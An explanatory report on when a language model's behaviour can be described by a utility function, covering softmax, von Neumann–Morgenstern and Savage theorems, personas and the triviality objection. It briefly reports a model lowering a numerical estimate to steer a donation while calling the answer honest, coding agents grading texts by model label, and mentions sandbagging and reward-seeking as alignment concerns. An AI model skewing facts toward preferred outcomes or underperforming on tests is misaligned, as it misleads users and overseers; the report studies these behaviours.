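# When is it legitimate to attribute a utility function to a language model policy?

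## What does it mean to say that a language model has a utility function?

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes that a chooser prefers. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe people's choices, and some AI researchers now use them to describe language models. A language model calculates which piece of text is likely to come next, and nobody writes a utility function into it. People who say that it has one are therefore interpreting its behaviour, and they may be making any of several claims, some much stronger than others.

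How we interpret the claim that a model has a utility function matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) argues that the risk from an AI system depends on its goals and values as well as its abilities, and uses utility functions to look for those values. One worry is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly et al., 2026) points out that a model cannot strategically pursue a misaligned goal unless its preferences influence what it does. Whether a model has such preferences is a factual question, and the answer depends on what "having" them means.

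### From text to choices

Language models process text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The text a model receives is the prompt. Suppose a user has $100 to give away and writes a prompt with two options: A, a charity that buys malaria nets, and B, an opera house. In the prompt, the user asks for a single letter in reply.

The program turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers. As Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain, it passes these lists through a stack of layers, which combine information from across the text, and converts the result into one score for every token in its vocabulary. This score is the token's logit. It can be any number, positive or negative. A formula with the name softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences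 of Language Models*, write it as

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

where uᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is.

Imagine a vocabulary of only three tokens: "A" with a logit of 3, "B" with a logit of 2, and "I", the first word of a refusal such as "I can't decide for you", with a logit of 0. Softmax gives these probabilities, in rounded figures:

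| Temperature | "A" (malaria nets) | "B" (opera house) | "I" (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |

The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities. Lowering the temperature towards zero makes the program pick "A" almost every time, and raising it makes the three tokens closer to equally likely.

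A policy is a rule that gives each situation a probability distribution over actions. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. This report calls a model described this way a token-level policy. To write a longer reply, the program repeatedly draws a token from the model's distribution and adds it to the text, so a page of advice is the result of many actions.

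Buchanan and Foster prove that softmax is mathematically identical to a standard economic model of choice, the random utility model. In that model, each option has a utility plus some random noise, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. The logits are the utilities, and the temperature sets the size of the noise. In this narrow sense every language model has utilities, but they are utilities of tokens. The 3 in the example is the utility of the letter "A" in one particular prompt. If the user swaps the two options, so that "A" stands for the opera house, the architecture doesn't guarantee that the higher score will move to "B". Buchanan and Foster therefore treat the conditions for a stable preference as something to test. Among the twelve models they studied, moving an option to a different place in the menu could change the value a model gave it.

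### Training and reward

The logits come from the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of books, articles, code and online conversation. The result is a base model, which continues any text in a plausible way. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes post-training as adjusting the weights on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" until the Assistant's replies better match what the developer prefers. Some of this is fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader (a person, a program or another model) gives each answer a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

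A trained model's utility function, if it has one, is different from the reward used to train it. A reward is a number that a grader attaches to an output during training. A utility function ranks outcomes in the world and shows up in what the model does after training, when there may be no grader. In the charity example, a grader might give 1 point to any reply that names an option and 0 to a refusal. Training on that reward would lower the probability of "I" and treat "A" and "B" alike. The trained model could still strongly favour the malaria charity because of what it absorbed in pretraining.

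*Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward shapes a network's internal workings, whereas utility functions "express the relative goodness of outcomes". Reinforcement learning can also unintentionally change traits that the reward does not target. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, model how these traits grow or shrink during training, and their equation closely tracked the changes they measured in language models.

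None of this rules out that a model might come to aim at reward itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested this possibility on four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model, all from one training run without safety training. The paper argues that a model can earn high reward under almost any reward function by tracking what its grader wants. If reinforcement learning is the main cause of reward-seeking, later versions should therefore respond more strongly to their beliefs about the grader than earlier ones do. How reward relates to what a model ends up pursuing has to be tested by experiment, because it doesn't follow from the definition of either term.

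### Preference and utility

A preference compares two options. Someone who prefers the malaria charity to the opera house takes the charity to be more desirable or more choice-worthy, according to the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). If someone's preferences put all the options in a single order, with ties allowed but no loops or gaps, numbers can represent that order.

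An ordinal utility function records only the order of outcomes. If a chooser would rather the $100 went to the malaria charity than to the opera house, and would rather it went to the opera house than stayed in the bank, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 are correct, and so are 1,000, 2 and 1, because the size of the gaps has no meaning. This makes ordinal utilities useless for averaging. An even chance of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, which is higher than the 2.5 average for an even chance of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. But changing the 5 to a 10 would preserve the order of the four outcomes and raise the second gamble's average to 5, putting it ahead of the first.

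A cardinal utility function also measures how far apart the outcomes are. The usual way to construct one is with lotteries, options that yield each of several outcomes with a stated probability. Set the utility of leaving the money in the bank at 0 and that of the malaria charity at 1. Then offer the chooser either a certain donation to the opera house or a lottery that pays the malaria charity with some probability and otherwise leaves the money in the bank. If the chooser is indifferent when that probability is 3/4, the opera house has a utility of 3/4, because

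(3/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 0) = 3/4.

The left-hand side is the lottery's expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. An expected-utility maximizer always takes the available option with the highest expected utility. The method depends on the chooser evaluating lotteries this way, which it does only if its preferences obey certain axioms.

Even cardinal utilities have an arbitrary zero and unit, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. A scale on which the bank gets 1, the opera house 4 and the malaria charity 5 describes the same preferences. The numbers are therefore not comparable between choosers. If one language model's utility for the malaria charity is 5 and another's is 2, the first does not necessarily value the charity more.

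Scholars disagree about what a preference is. *On the recent philosophy of decision theory* (Moscati, 2021) traces the recent dispute to the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who hold that someone prefers x to y if and only if they would choose x given the opportunity. On this view, "preference" does not refer to anything behind the choice. Critics such as the philosopher Daniel Hausman reply that choices come from preferences and beliefs together, so the same choice can have different sources. Someone might choose a malaria charity over an opera house out of concern for children's lives, or because they believe the opera house has closed. Francesco Guala takes a third position, that a preference is a disposition to choose in certain ways under certain circumstances. The mechanism behind the disposition is psychological in a human being, and something else in a committee, a jellyfish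 or a robot.

### Three claims

Much the same disagreement reappears when researchers talk about language models, and it helps to separate three claims.

The weakest is the as-if claim that some utility function reproduces the choices an observer has recorded. Suppose a researcher runs the charity prompt 100 times, swapping the order of the options in half of the runs, and the model picks the malaria charity 74 times. A function that gives the malaria charity a suitably higher utility than the opera house, plus random noise, fits this record. The claim is only about these 100 answers, and implies nothing about what the model will do in another conversation or how it arrives at its answers.

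The predictive claim goes further and holds that a simple utility function, fitted to some of a model's choices, predicts its choices in new contexts. Our researcher might now expect the same model to recommend more for malaria nets when another user asks how to divide $100,000 between the two organizations, but this could turn out to be false. Slama and colleagues ran a test of this type with 72 real entities. They asked five models which entity in each pair they preferred and, in separate queries, which one a user should donate to. The rankings from the two sets of answers agreed almost perfectly. But when correct answers to reading questions would earn money for one of the entities, only two of the five models were more accurate on behalf of entities they preferred, and the differences were small. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, likewise warn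 that a coherent ranking of outcomes does not show that the preferred outcome motivates a model's work. Since a predictive claim may hold for a model's advice but not its effort, whoever makes one needs to state the contexts it covers.

Games offer another way to check whether a model's stated preferences predict its behavior. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to direct questions, then used them to predict outcomes in the final round of a set of games, where the models had no later moves to plan for. The predictions differed from the observed play most consistently on how much money the model itself would receive.

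The causal claim is that something inside the model plays the role of valuing outcomes and produces its choices. In the charity case, some internal state would represent the malaria donation as the better outcome and cause the model to answer "A". Changing that state should shift the single-letter answer, the donation advice and the division of the $100,000 together. Other mechanisms could produce the same 74 answers out of 100. The model might be repeating the usual recommendation of charity-rating websites, or favouring whichever name appeared more often in its training text. Moscati notes that one established school of decision research explains human choices by simple rules of thumb, without appealing to preferences.

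*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that bears on this claim. A user asks for an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentions a bet with a friend, under which they will donate to a good cause if the estimate is above a threshold and to a bad one otherwise. A second version of the prompt swaps the causes. Most models gave different estimates in the two versions. In one run, where an estimate below 40 million would send the donation to the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, then revised the figure downwards several times until it reached 36 million. Along the way, the summary of its reasoning described the answer as honest.

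The two prompts differ only in which result helps the good cause, so the comparison shows that the consequence itself affects the answer. A ranking of charities cannot show that. The comparison does not identify what in the network produces this effect. Betley and colleagues infer the models' values from behaviour, acknowledge that these attributions may be mistaken, and do not assume that a model pursues the same values elsewhere. Philosophers of mind also disagree about whether behavioural evidence is enough. According to Beckmann and Butlin, interpretationists hold that a system has desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough, while representationalists also look for internal representations that play the right role. A successful predictive claim would therefore satisfy interpretationists, but representationalists would want the causal claim as well.

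### What would the utility function belong to?

In the sentence "the model prefers the malaria charity", "the model" can refer to at least three things. One is the token-level policy, the complete rule that maps texts to next tokens. This rule covers far more than the helpful assistant's replies. For example, given the opening of a speech by a miser who despises all charities, it will continue the speech in character. A utility function for the whole policy would have to account for both the miser's lines and the assistant's advice.

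Another candidate is the persona, a character that the model produces in response to its training and prompt. Marks and colleagues compare the language model to an author and the Assistant to one of the author's characters. They consider it risky to attribute goals to the model but sensible to attribute them to the character, just as a reader can discuss what a person in a novel wants. On this reading, the preference for malaria nets belongs to the Assistant, and a prompt for a devoted opera patron would produce the opposite preference from the same weights.

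How much of an AI assistant's behaviour the persona explains is an open question. At one extreme is the view that the underlying model has alien goals of its own and merely plays the Assistant. At the other is the view that the model is a neutral simulator and all the goals belong to the characters. Marks and colleagues report an observation that bears on this question. They wrote a user message in which a coin toss would decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one that it disprefers, and ended the text just before the result. The model continued the user's sentence with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time, and with the opposite result 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, its base model typically gave the two results about equal probability. The preference therefore appeared in the user's words rather than the Assistant's, although the researchers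 do not think such observations settle much.

Beckmann and Butlin draw finer distinctions, under which the chooser could be the abstract model, a particular piece of hardware that runs it, or the model as it takes part in a single conversation. Which one we pick affects what counts as inconsistency. If the model picks the malaria charity in one conversation and the opera house in the next, this may be one inconsistent chooser or two choosers with different preferences.

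The remaining candidate is an agent, which is a language model inside a program that lets it use tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, and that often keeps a memory between sessions. An agent's actions include bank transfers and file edits, so its utility function would range over changes in the world. What it does also depends on the software and instructions around the model. Betley and colleagues asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to grade texts that one model had written but that were labeled with the names of different models. Both agents gave higher marks to texts labeled with the name of a more capable model. An instruction to rate fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Similarly, a donation agent whose memory file records that its user loves opera might send the $100 to the opera house, while the same model without the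 file answers "A".

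## What do representation theorems prove, and what do they assume?

A representation theorem is a proof that if preferences obey certain axioms, some utility function describes them. Economists use these theorems to justify putting numbers on people's preferences, and some researchers now test whether language models satisfy the same axioms. The theorems all take preferences as given, so anyone who applies one to a language model must first define the model's preferences, which requires several choices that the mathematics does not settle.

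### Putting outcomes in order

The simplest theorem concerns ordinal utility and has two axioms. Completeness means that for any two options, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and the same goes for "considers at least as good as" in place of "prefers". Suppose that the options are countable, which means that someone could write them down in a list, possibly an endless one. The chooser's preferences are then complete and transitive if and only if there is a function u such that

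u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when the chooser considers A at least as good as B.

If the list is finite, we can build the function by setting each option's utility to the number of options that the chooser considers worse. In the charity example, leaving the $100 in the bank gets 0, the opera house gets 1 and the malaria charity gets 2.

An endless list needs a small change, because an option might have infinitely many others below it. Give the first option on the list a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on, and let an option's utility be the total weight of everything below it. The weights add to 1, so every total is finite. If the chooser prefers the malaria charity to the opera house, then by transitivity everything below the opera house is also below the charity. The opera house is below the charity too, so the charity's total is higher. Tied options have the same options below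 them and get the same total. By completeness, every pair of options is either ranked or tied, so these two cases cover every pair.

A language model has a finite vocabulary, so the set of finite texts is countable, and the theorem covers any collection of outcomes that a prompt can describe. The theorem still assumes that the preferences obey its axioms, and philosophers disagree about whether even a rational person's preferences must. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether someone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Some philosophers reject transitivity for cases where a different feature stands out in each comparison, such as speed for one pair of cars and safety for another. A common defence of transitivity is that a clever trader could lead anyone who violates it through a series of swaps to a certain loss.

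### Measuring the gaps

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem that yields cardinal utilities from preferences over lotteries, provided those preferences satisfy four axioms. Two of the axioms are completeness, which must hold for every pair of lotteries, and transitivity, which must hold for every trio.

The third axiom is continuity. If B lies between A and C in the chooser's ranking, there must be some probability p at which a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise is as good as B. This rules out outcomes so bad that no probability of them, however small, is worth accepting for a modest gain. The encyclopedia points out that many people who think they would never risk death for $10 would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a tiny risk of death.

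The fourth axiom, independence, requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, leaves their order unchanged. Someone who prefers the malaria charity to the opera house should also prefer a coin toss between the charity and the bank to a coin toss between the opera house and the bank.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a chooser's preferences obey all four axioms if and only if some function u on outcomes has this property: the chooser always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. For a lottery that gives outcome Oₖ with probability pₖ, the expected utility is

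EU = Σₖ pₖ · u(Oₖ).

The theorem also assumes that the chooser has preferences over every mixture of the available lotteries, and that a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries is the same option as a simple lottery with the same odds of each final prize.

In the earlier charity example, the malaria charity had a utility of 1 and the bank 0. The opera house had 0.75, because the chooser considered it exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of the malaria charity and otherwise the bank. These numbers now predict a choice that nobody has yet offered:

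- The opera lottery gives a 60% chance of the opera house and a 40% chance of the bank. Its expected utility is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.45.
- The malaria lottery gives a 50% chance of the malaria charity and a 50% chance of the bank. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

The axioms imply that the chooser should take the malaria lottery. By independence, we can replace the opera house in the opera lottery with the equally good 75% chance of the malaria charity. That leaves a 45% chance of the malaria charity (60% of 75%) and otherwise the bank. The malaria lottery offers the same two outcomes but a 50% chance of the charity, so it is better. The general proof likewise reduces every lottery to a chance of the best outcome and compares the chances.

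The utilities are unique up to positive affine transformation. If u represents the preferences, so does any function a·u + b with a greater than zero, and no other function represents them through expected utility. On the earlier scale from 1 to 5, with the opera house at 4 (a = 4 and b = 1), the opera lottery is worth 2.8 and the malaria lottery 3, so the prediction is unchanged. Taking square roots of the original utilities keeps the order of the three outcomes but raises the opera house to about 0.87. The opera lottery is then worth 0.52, more than the malaria lottery, so the prediction is wrong. The theorem fixes the ratios between gaps in utility. On every permissible scale, the gap between the bank and the opera house is three times the gap between the opera house and the malaria charity.

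People often break the independence axiom. The economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in the early 1950s, and the encyclopedia gives a version with a hundred numbered tickets. Many people would rather have $2,400 for certain than a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many of them would also rather have a 33% chance of $2,500 than a 34% chance of $2,400. If they were maximizing expected utility, their choice of the certain $2,400 would imply that

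0.34 u($2,400) > 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0),

and their choice of the 33% chance would imply the reverse. No assignment of utilities to these amounts of money can satisfy both, so a chooser with this pattern has no utility function of the von Neumann–Morgenstern kind over them. It may still have an ordinal one.

### When nobody states the probabilities

Most decisions come without stated odds, and in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem that derives a chooser's probabilities as well as its utilities. He separated states of the world, which the chooser can't control, from outcomes, which it cares about, and treated an act as a rule that gives an outcome for each state. For example, a $100 donation to the opera house might lead to a new production if the house survives the year and to a payment to creditors if it closes. If preferences over acts obey Savage's six axioms, they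 determine a single probability function over states and a utility function that is unique up to positive affine transformation. Someone who would rather stake a prize on survival than on closure must consider survival more likely. But the theorem requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that yields a new production at an opera house that has closed. It also requires outcomes to be equally desirable in every state. Its counterpart of independence is reasonable only if acts don't affect the probabilities of states, and a large enough donation might keep the opera house open. Later work has weakened some of these demands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Gaifman and Liu obtained essentially Savage's result in 2018 while assuming only two distinct acts that each give the same outcome in every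 state.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey removed the division between acts, states and outcomes. In his theory, all three are propositions, and the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by how likely each would be if it were true:

Des(p) = Σᵢ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p).

The probabilities can therefore depend on the act. If a large donation gives the opera house a 90% chance of survival, and the donor assigns 8 to donating and seeing it survive and −2 to donating and seeing it close, the donation's desirability is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the corresponding representation theorem in the 1960s. It assumes completeness, transitivity and continuity, an axiom under which "p or q" can't be better or worse than both p and q, and an axiom called impartiality, which makes it possible to compare probabilities.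 Jeffrey wrote of impartiality that it "is there because we need it". The theorem also assumes that the chooser can divide every proposition into finer ones without end. Its options are more realistic, but its result is less definite, because two probability functions that disagree about which of two events is more likely can both fit the same preferences unless the theorist adds further conditions.

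### Does a representation describe a mind?

If a chooser obeys every axiom, the theorems are compatible with both an as-if and a realist reading of its utility function. On the as-if reading, the function is only a compact summary of the chooser's preferences. The realist reading holds that it describes desires that the chooser has and that explain its choices.

An example from the philosopher Lyle Zynda makes the realist reading harder to defend. Savage's theorem gives a single probability function, but even so, the same preferences can be described in other ways. Suppose a chooser's preferences fit a probability of 0.75 that the opera house survives and 0.25 that it closes. Multiplying each probability by 9 and adding 1 gives 7.75 and 3.25, which are not probabilities because they add up to 11. But someone who subtracts 1 from each, weights the utilities by the results, and takes the option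 with the highest total will make exactly the same choices. The chooser therefore fits two descriptions, one with probabilities and expected utility, the other with different degrees of belief and a different rule. A realist has to explain whether these are rival psychological theories or two notations for one theory. *Realism and representations in decision theory* proposes an account of when two representations are equivalent, arguing that without one it is unclear what even the usual description means.

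Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that a representation theorem alone gives no reason to believe that a chooser really is an expected-utility maximizer. They point out that we can represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller, although it isn't one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences, and so his behaviour, unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger but still acts to keep her safe. The theorem still assigns him his old probabilities and utilities, which no longer describe what he thinks or wants.

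Meacham and Weisberg argue that a defender who calls such a case impossible is adding a psychological assumption to the theorem, namely that desires and behaviour can't diverge so far. If the assumption is empirical, they think the evidence counts against it. Someone who knows that cockroaches are harmless may still leave the room to avoid one, because fear interferes with the effect of belief on action. If the assumption is true by definition, they consider the resulting notion of utility uninteresting. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, similarly argues that nothing in the theorems shows that the probabilities constructed from someone's preferences match their actual degrees of belief.

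In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) defend a realist position they call mentalism against behaviourists such as Gul and Pesendorfer. Dietrich and List argue that equating preferences with choices confuses the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists study pots, but their theories are about the societies that made them. If our best theories of choice include states that play the role of preferences and beliefs, we should provisionally accept that these states exist, just as physicists accept that electrons do.

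Dietrich and List discuss an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a dinner guest takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small one when the large one is gone. No ranking of apples fits both choices. The guest might be following a norm of politeness, seeking the host's approval, or valuing combinations of an apple and a setting. Each hypothesis fits both choices, but they differ in what they predict the guest would say if asked or do at another dinner. Dietrich and List conclude that there is a fact about which hypothesis is correct, and that researchers should look for more kinds of evidence to find it.

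This argument is compatible with Meacham and Weisberg's criticism, because they object to inferring realism from a theorem, while this argument supports realism by the success of a theory of choice. For a language model, the argument works only if a theory that includes preferences is among the best theories of the model's behaviour. Dietrich and List reject the "dogma" that explanations of behaviour must involve maximizing something, and mention simple rules of thumb as a serious alternative. A realist about a model's utilities would have to show that the utility function explains the model's behaviour better than such rules do.

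The purpose of the attribution matters too. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the mentalist interpretation is better for describing choices, but that we need the behaviourist one when we use the theory to say how someone ought to choose. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, disagrees about description, arguing that even those who want to explain choices by everyday beliefs and desires should treat the preferences in their models as behavioural. If Okasha is right, a researcher who uses a utility function to explain a language model's behaviour is making a claim about its internal states and needs evidence for them. Thoma's view would allow the researcher to interpret the utility function behaviourally and look for the explanation elsewhere.

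### What are a language model's outcomes and preferences?

Before applying any of these theorems to a language model, a researcher must decide what the outcomes are. When a model answers "A" to the charity prompt, the outcome could be the letter, the finished reply, the donation described in the prompt or a real transfer of money. If the question is hypothetical, no money is transferred, so the answers can at most show preferences over described events. The same is true of lotteries, because nobody runs the lottery when a model picks "a 60% chance of the opera house", and the model has only responded to a sentence about a probability.

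Whether choices satisfy the axioms also depends on how much detail the outcomes include. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives an example in which someone at an online shop must decide whether to refund a customer, and each outcome records both the shop's cash flow and whether the decision follows its returns policy. A customer-service model might refund €10 for a faulty product but refuse €10 to a customer who is lying. An observer who records only the cash would see the model prefer losing €10 in one conversation and keeping it in the other. Recording whether each decision follows the policy removes the inconsistency. But adding detail without limit would make every choice unique, and then no pattern of choices could violate an axiom.

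The researcher also has to decide which output expresses a preference. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026), which tests language models on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, includes an example from a version of Qwen3. The prompt offers three answers, A ($20), B ($30) or "Indifferent". The model writes in its reasoning that, as an AI, it has no personal preferences and can't receive money. After going back and forth, the reasoning settles on "Indifferent", but the final answer is B. A researcher would therefore record a preference for more money from the final answer but indifference from the reasoning.

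### Do sampled answers form a preference relation?

A preference relation specifies whether the chooser considers A at least as good as B for each pair of options, whereas a language model's policy assigns probabilities to possible outputs. Tak and colleagues had their models always output the most probable token, which gives one answer to each prompt but doesn't show whether that token's probability was 51% or 99%. For risky choices, they varied the wording, the amounts and the odds, counted how often the model gambled, and fitted a curve to the frequencies.

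A researcher needs a rule to turn choice frequencies into a preference relation. The rule might be that the model prefers whatever it picks more than half the time. A more cautious rule might require 75% and count anything closer as indifference. The 75% rule can produce a violation of transitivity even when a utility function with added noise generates every answer. Suppose a random utility model assigns utilities of 1.7, 0.85 and 0 to the malaria charity, the opera house and the bank. With the type of noise that matches softmax at a temperature of 1, the charity beats the opera house 70% of the time, the opera house beats the bank 70% of the time, and the charity beats the bank about 85% of the time. Under the 75% rule, the model is indifferent between the charity and the opera house and between the opera house and the bank, but prefers the charity to the bank. This relation is not transitive,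 so the ordinal theorem does not apply to it.

The majority rule recovers the right order here, but it can fail when a model produces several personas. Suppose three personas each answer a third of the prompts. The first prefers the charity to the opera house and the opera house to the bank. The second ranks them opera house, bank, charity, and the third ranks them bank, charity, opera house. In the pooled answers, the charity beats the opera house, the opera house beats the bank, and the bank beats the charity, each two times out of three. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle even though each persona's preferences are transitive. A researcher can avoid the majority rule by fitting a random utility model directly to the frequencies, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem then doesn't guarantee that the model will fit, because the theorem's axioms concern definite preferences.

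### How a forced choice creates completeness

Many tests of preference ask a model for a single letter, "A" or "B". If a preference is just a choice, this format guarantees that the model satisfies the completeness axiom, because the model must choose. The encyclopedia makes the same point about the behaviourist view in general.

The earlier charity prompt shows how much discarding refusals can hide. At a temperature of 1, the model refused 3.5% of the time, and its remaining answers were 73% "A" and 27% "B". If the logit of the refusal token is raised from 0 to 5, the model refuses 84% of the time, but the split among the remaining answers is the same. Discarding refusals therefore makes a model that usually declines to compare the two causes look the same as one that almost always compares them.

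Forcing a choice can also make a consistent chooser look inconsistent. Benavoli and colleagues study people whose comparisons of paired answers are used to train models. They prove that someone forced to choose between options she can't compare will appear less than fully rational to a system that learns from her choices. She has no reason to pick either option, so she may pick at random and reverse herself the next time. If a language model also can't compare some options, forced choices could produce the same reversals. A researcher might then blame noise or a lack of values, when the real cause is that the model had no way to answer that the options were incomparable.

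Adding an "Indifferent" option solves only part of the problem, because being indifferent between two options differs from being unable to compare them. Tak and colleagues also asked the Qwen model to choose between $105 tomorrow and $100 today. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly noted that it couldn't tell which was better without an interest rate, and it finally answered "Indifferent". Philosophers distinguish the two by slightly improving one option. A chooser who is indifferent between $105 tomorrow and $100 today, and who prefers $106 tomorrow to $105 tomorrow, must by transitivity prefer $106 tomorrow to $100 today. If it still has no preference between those two, it wasn't indifferent in the sense that the theorems require, and no single utility function represents its preferences.

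## Does every language model maximize some utility function?

Suppose a model would rather donate to the malaria charity than to the opera house, to the opera house than to the bank, and to the bank than to the malaria charity. No utility function over the three donations fits these preferences. But if any difference between two texts can count as a difference in outcome, we can always find a utility function that the model maximizes. The triviality objection is that some utility function fits any behaviour, so attributing one to a model is uninformative. The premise is true, and it holds in an exact mathematical form for language models. Whether the conclusion follows depends on which claim about the model's utilities someone is making.

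### Rewarding whatever the system does

The AI researcher Rohin Shah points out that any policy maximizes some utility function over histories, where a history is a complete record of what a system observed and did. We can give a utility of 1 to every history in which the system follows its policy, and 0 to all the others. Following the policy then guarantees a utility of 1, the maximum. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* cites Shah for the conclusion that any history of behaviour is consistent with having a utility function.

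Shah gives the example of a robot that only twitches. It maximizes the utility function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches. But a robot with the goal of twitching would protect its power supply, and this one does nothing to stop someone from unplugging it.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) had already used a similar construction to argue that some reward function would produce aligned behaviour, provided that such behaviour is possible. Their function gives an AI system a reward every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to the set of all histories in which it behaves as its users intend. They added that a real reward model might be unable to represent this function or to learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

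The utility has to depend on the whole history. Suppose instead that a model earned one point for every token that matched its policy, and that its policy was to answer "A" and stop. That reply would earn two points, one for "A" and one for stopping. If the model began with "Well" instead, it would miss a point, but its policy might then prescribe ten more tokens, which would earn ten points, so the original policy would no longer be the best one.

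Shah's construction works well for a language model at a temperature of zero, which always outputs the most probable token. At any higher temperature, softmax gives every token some probability, so the policy can produce every possible text, and the construction assigns every history a utility of 1. A model that usually recommends malaria nets therefore maximizes the same function as one that usually recommends the opera.

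Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer a reward function from observed behaviour, have long known about this problem. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called it degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy then earns the same reward, so every policy is optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that any constant reward has the same effect.

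### A reward that fits the exact probabilities

If the reward is always zero, every possible behaviour is optimal, so that reward doesn't distinguish one language model from another. A stronger result is that for every language model, there is a reward for which its exact probabilities are the only optimal ones.

The result uses an entropy bonus, which is a payment for randomness. The entropy of a policy π at a text s is

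H = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s),

where the sum runs over all tokens a and the logarithm is natural. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Without a bonus, a maximizer has no reason to randomize unless its options are tied. A policy that picks "A" 80% of the time could then be optimal only if "A" and "B" were equally good, in which case every other split would be optimal too. If the chooser also receives β times the entropy, where β is a positive number, a particular mixture can be the single best policy.

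Let s′ be the text s with the token a added. The text ends when the model produces an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. The soft Bellman equations describe the best policy for a chooser who receives both a reward r and the entropy bonus:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′)

V(s) = β log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/β)

π*(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β)

Q(s,a) is the value of adding token a and choosing optimally from then on. V(s) is the value of having reached the text s, including all future bonuses, and is zero for a finished text. The optimal policy is π*. The equations are "soft" because V blends the values of all possible next tokens. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) explains that this blend approaches an ordinary maximum as the weight on entropy shrinks towards zero.

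Now take any policy π that gives every token a positive probability, and set

r(s,a) = β log π(a|s).

To solve the equations, start with texts that are one token short of the length limit. Whatever token comes next finishes the text, so V(s′) is zero and Q(s,a) = β log π(a|s). Putting this into the second equation gives

V(s) = β log Σₐ π(a|s) = β log 1 = 0,

because the probabilities add up to one. Texts that are two tokens short of the limit therefore also lead only to texts with a value of zero, and the same calculation applies to them. Repeating it all the way back to the prompt shows that V is zero everywhere. The third equation then gives π*(a|s) = exp(log π(a|s)) = π(a|s), so the policy we started with is optimal.

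Suppose that, in the charity prompt, a model answers "A" (malaria nets) with probability 0.8 and "B" (the opera house) with probability 0.2, and let β be 1. The reward is log 0.8, or −0.223, for "A" and log 0.2, or −1.609, for "B". A second model has the two probabilities reversed, so its reward function gives −1.609 to "A" and −0.223 to "B". The table shows how different policies score.

| Probability of "A" | Average reward (first model's function) | Entropy bonus | Total | Total under the second model's function |
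|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.223 | 0 | −0.223 | −1.609 |
| 80% | −0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | −0.832 |
| 50% | −0.916 | 0.693 | −0.223 | −0.223 |
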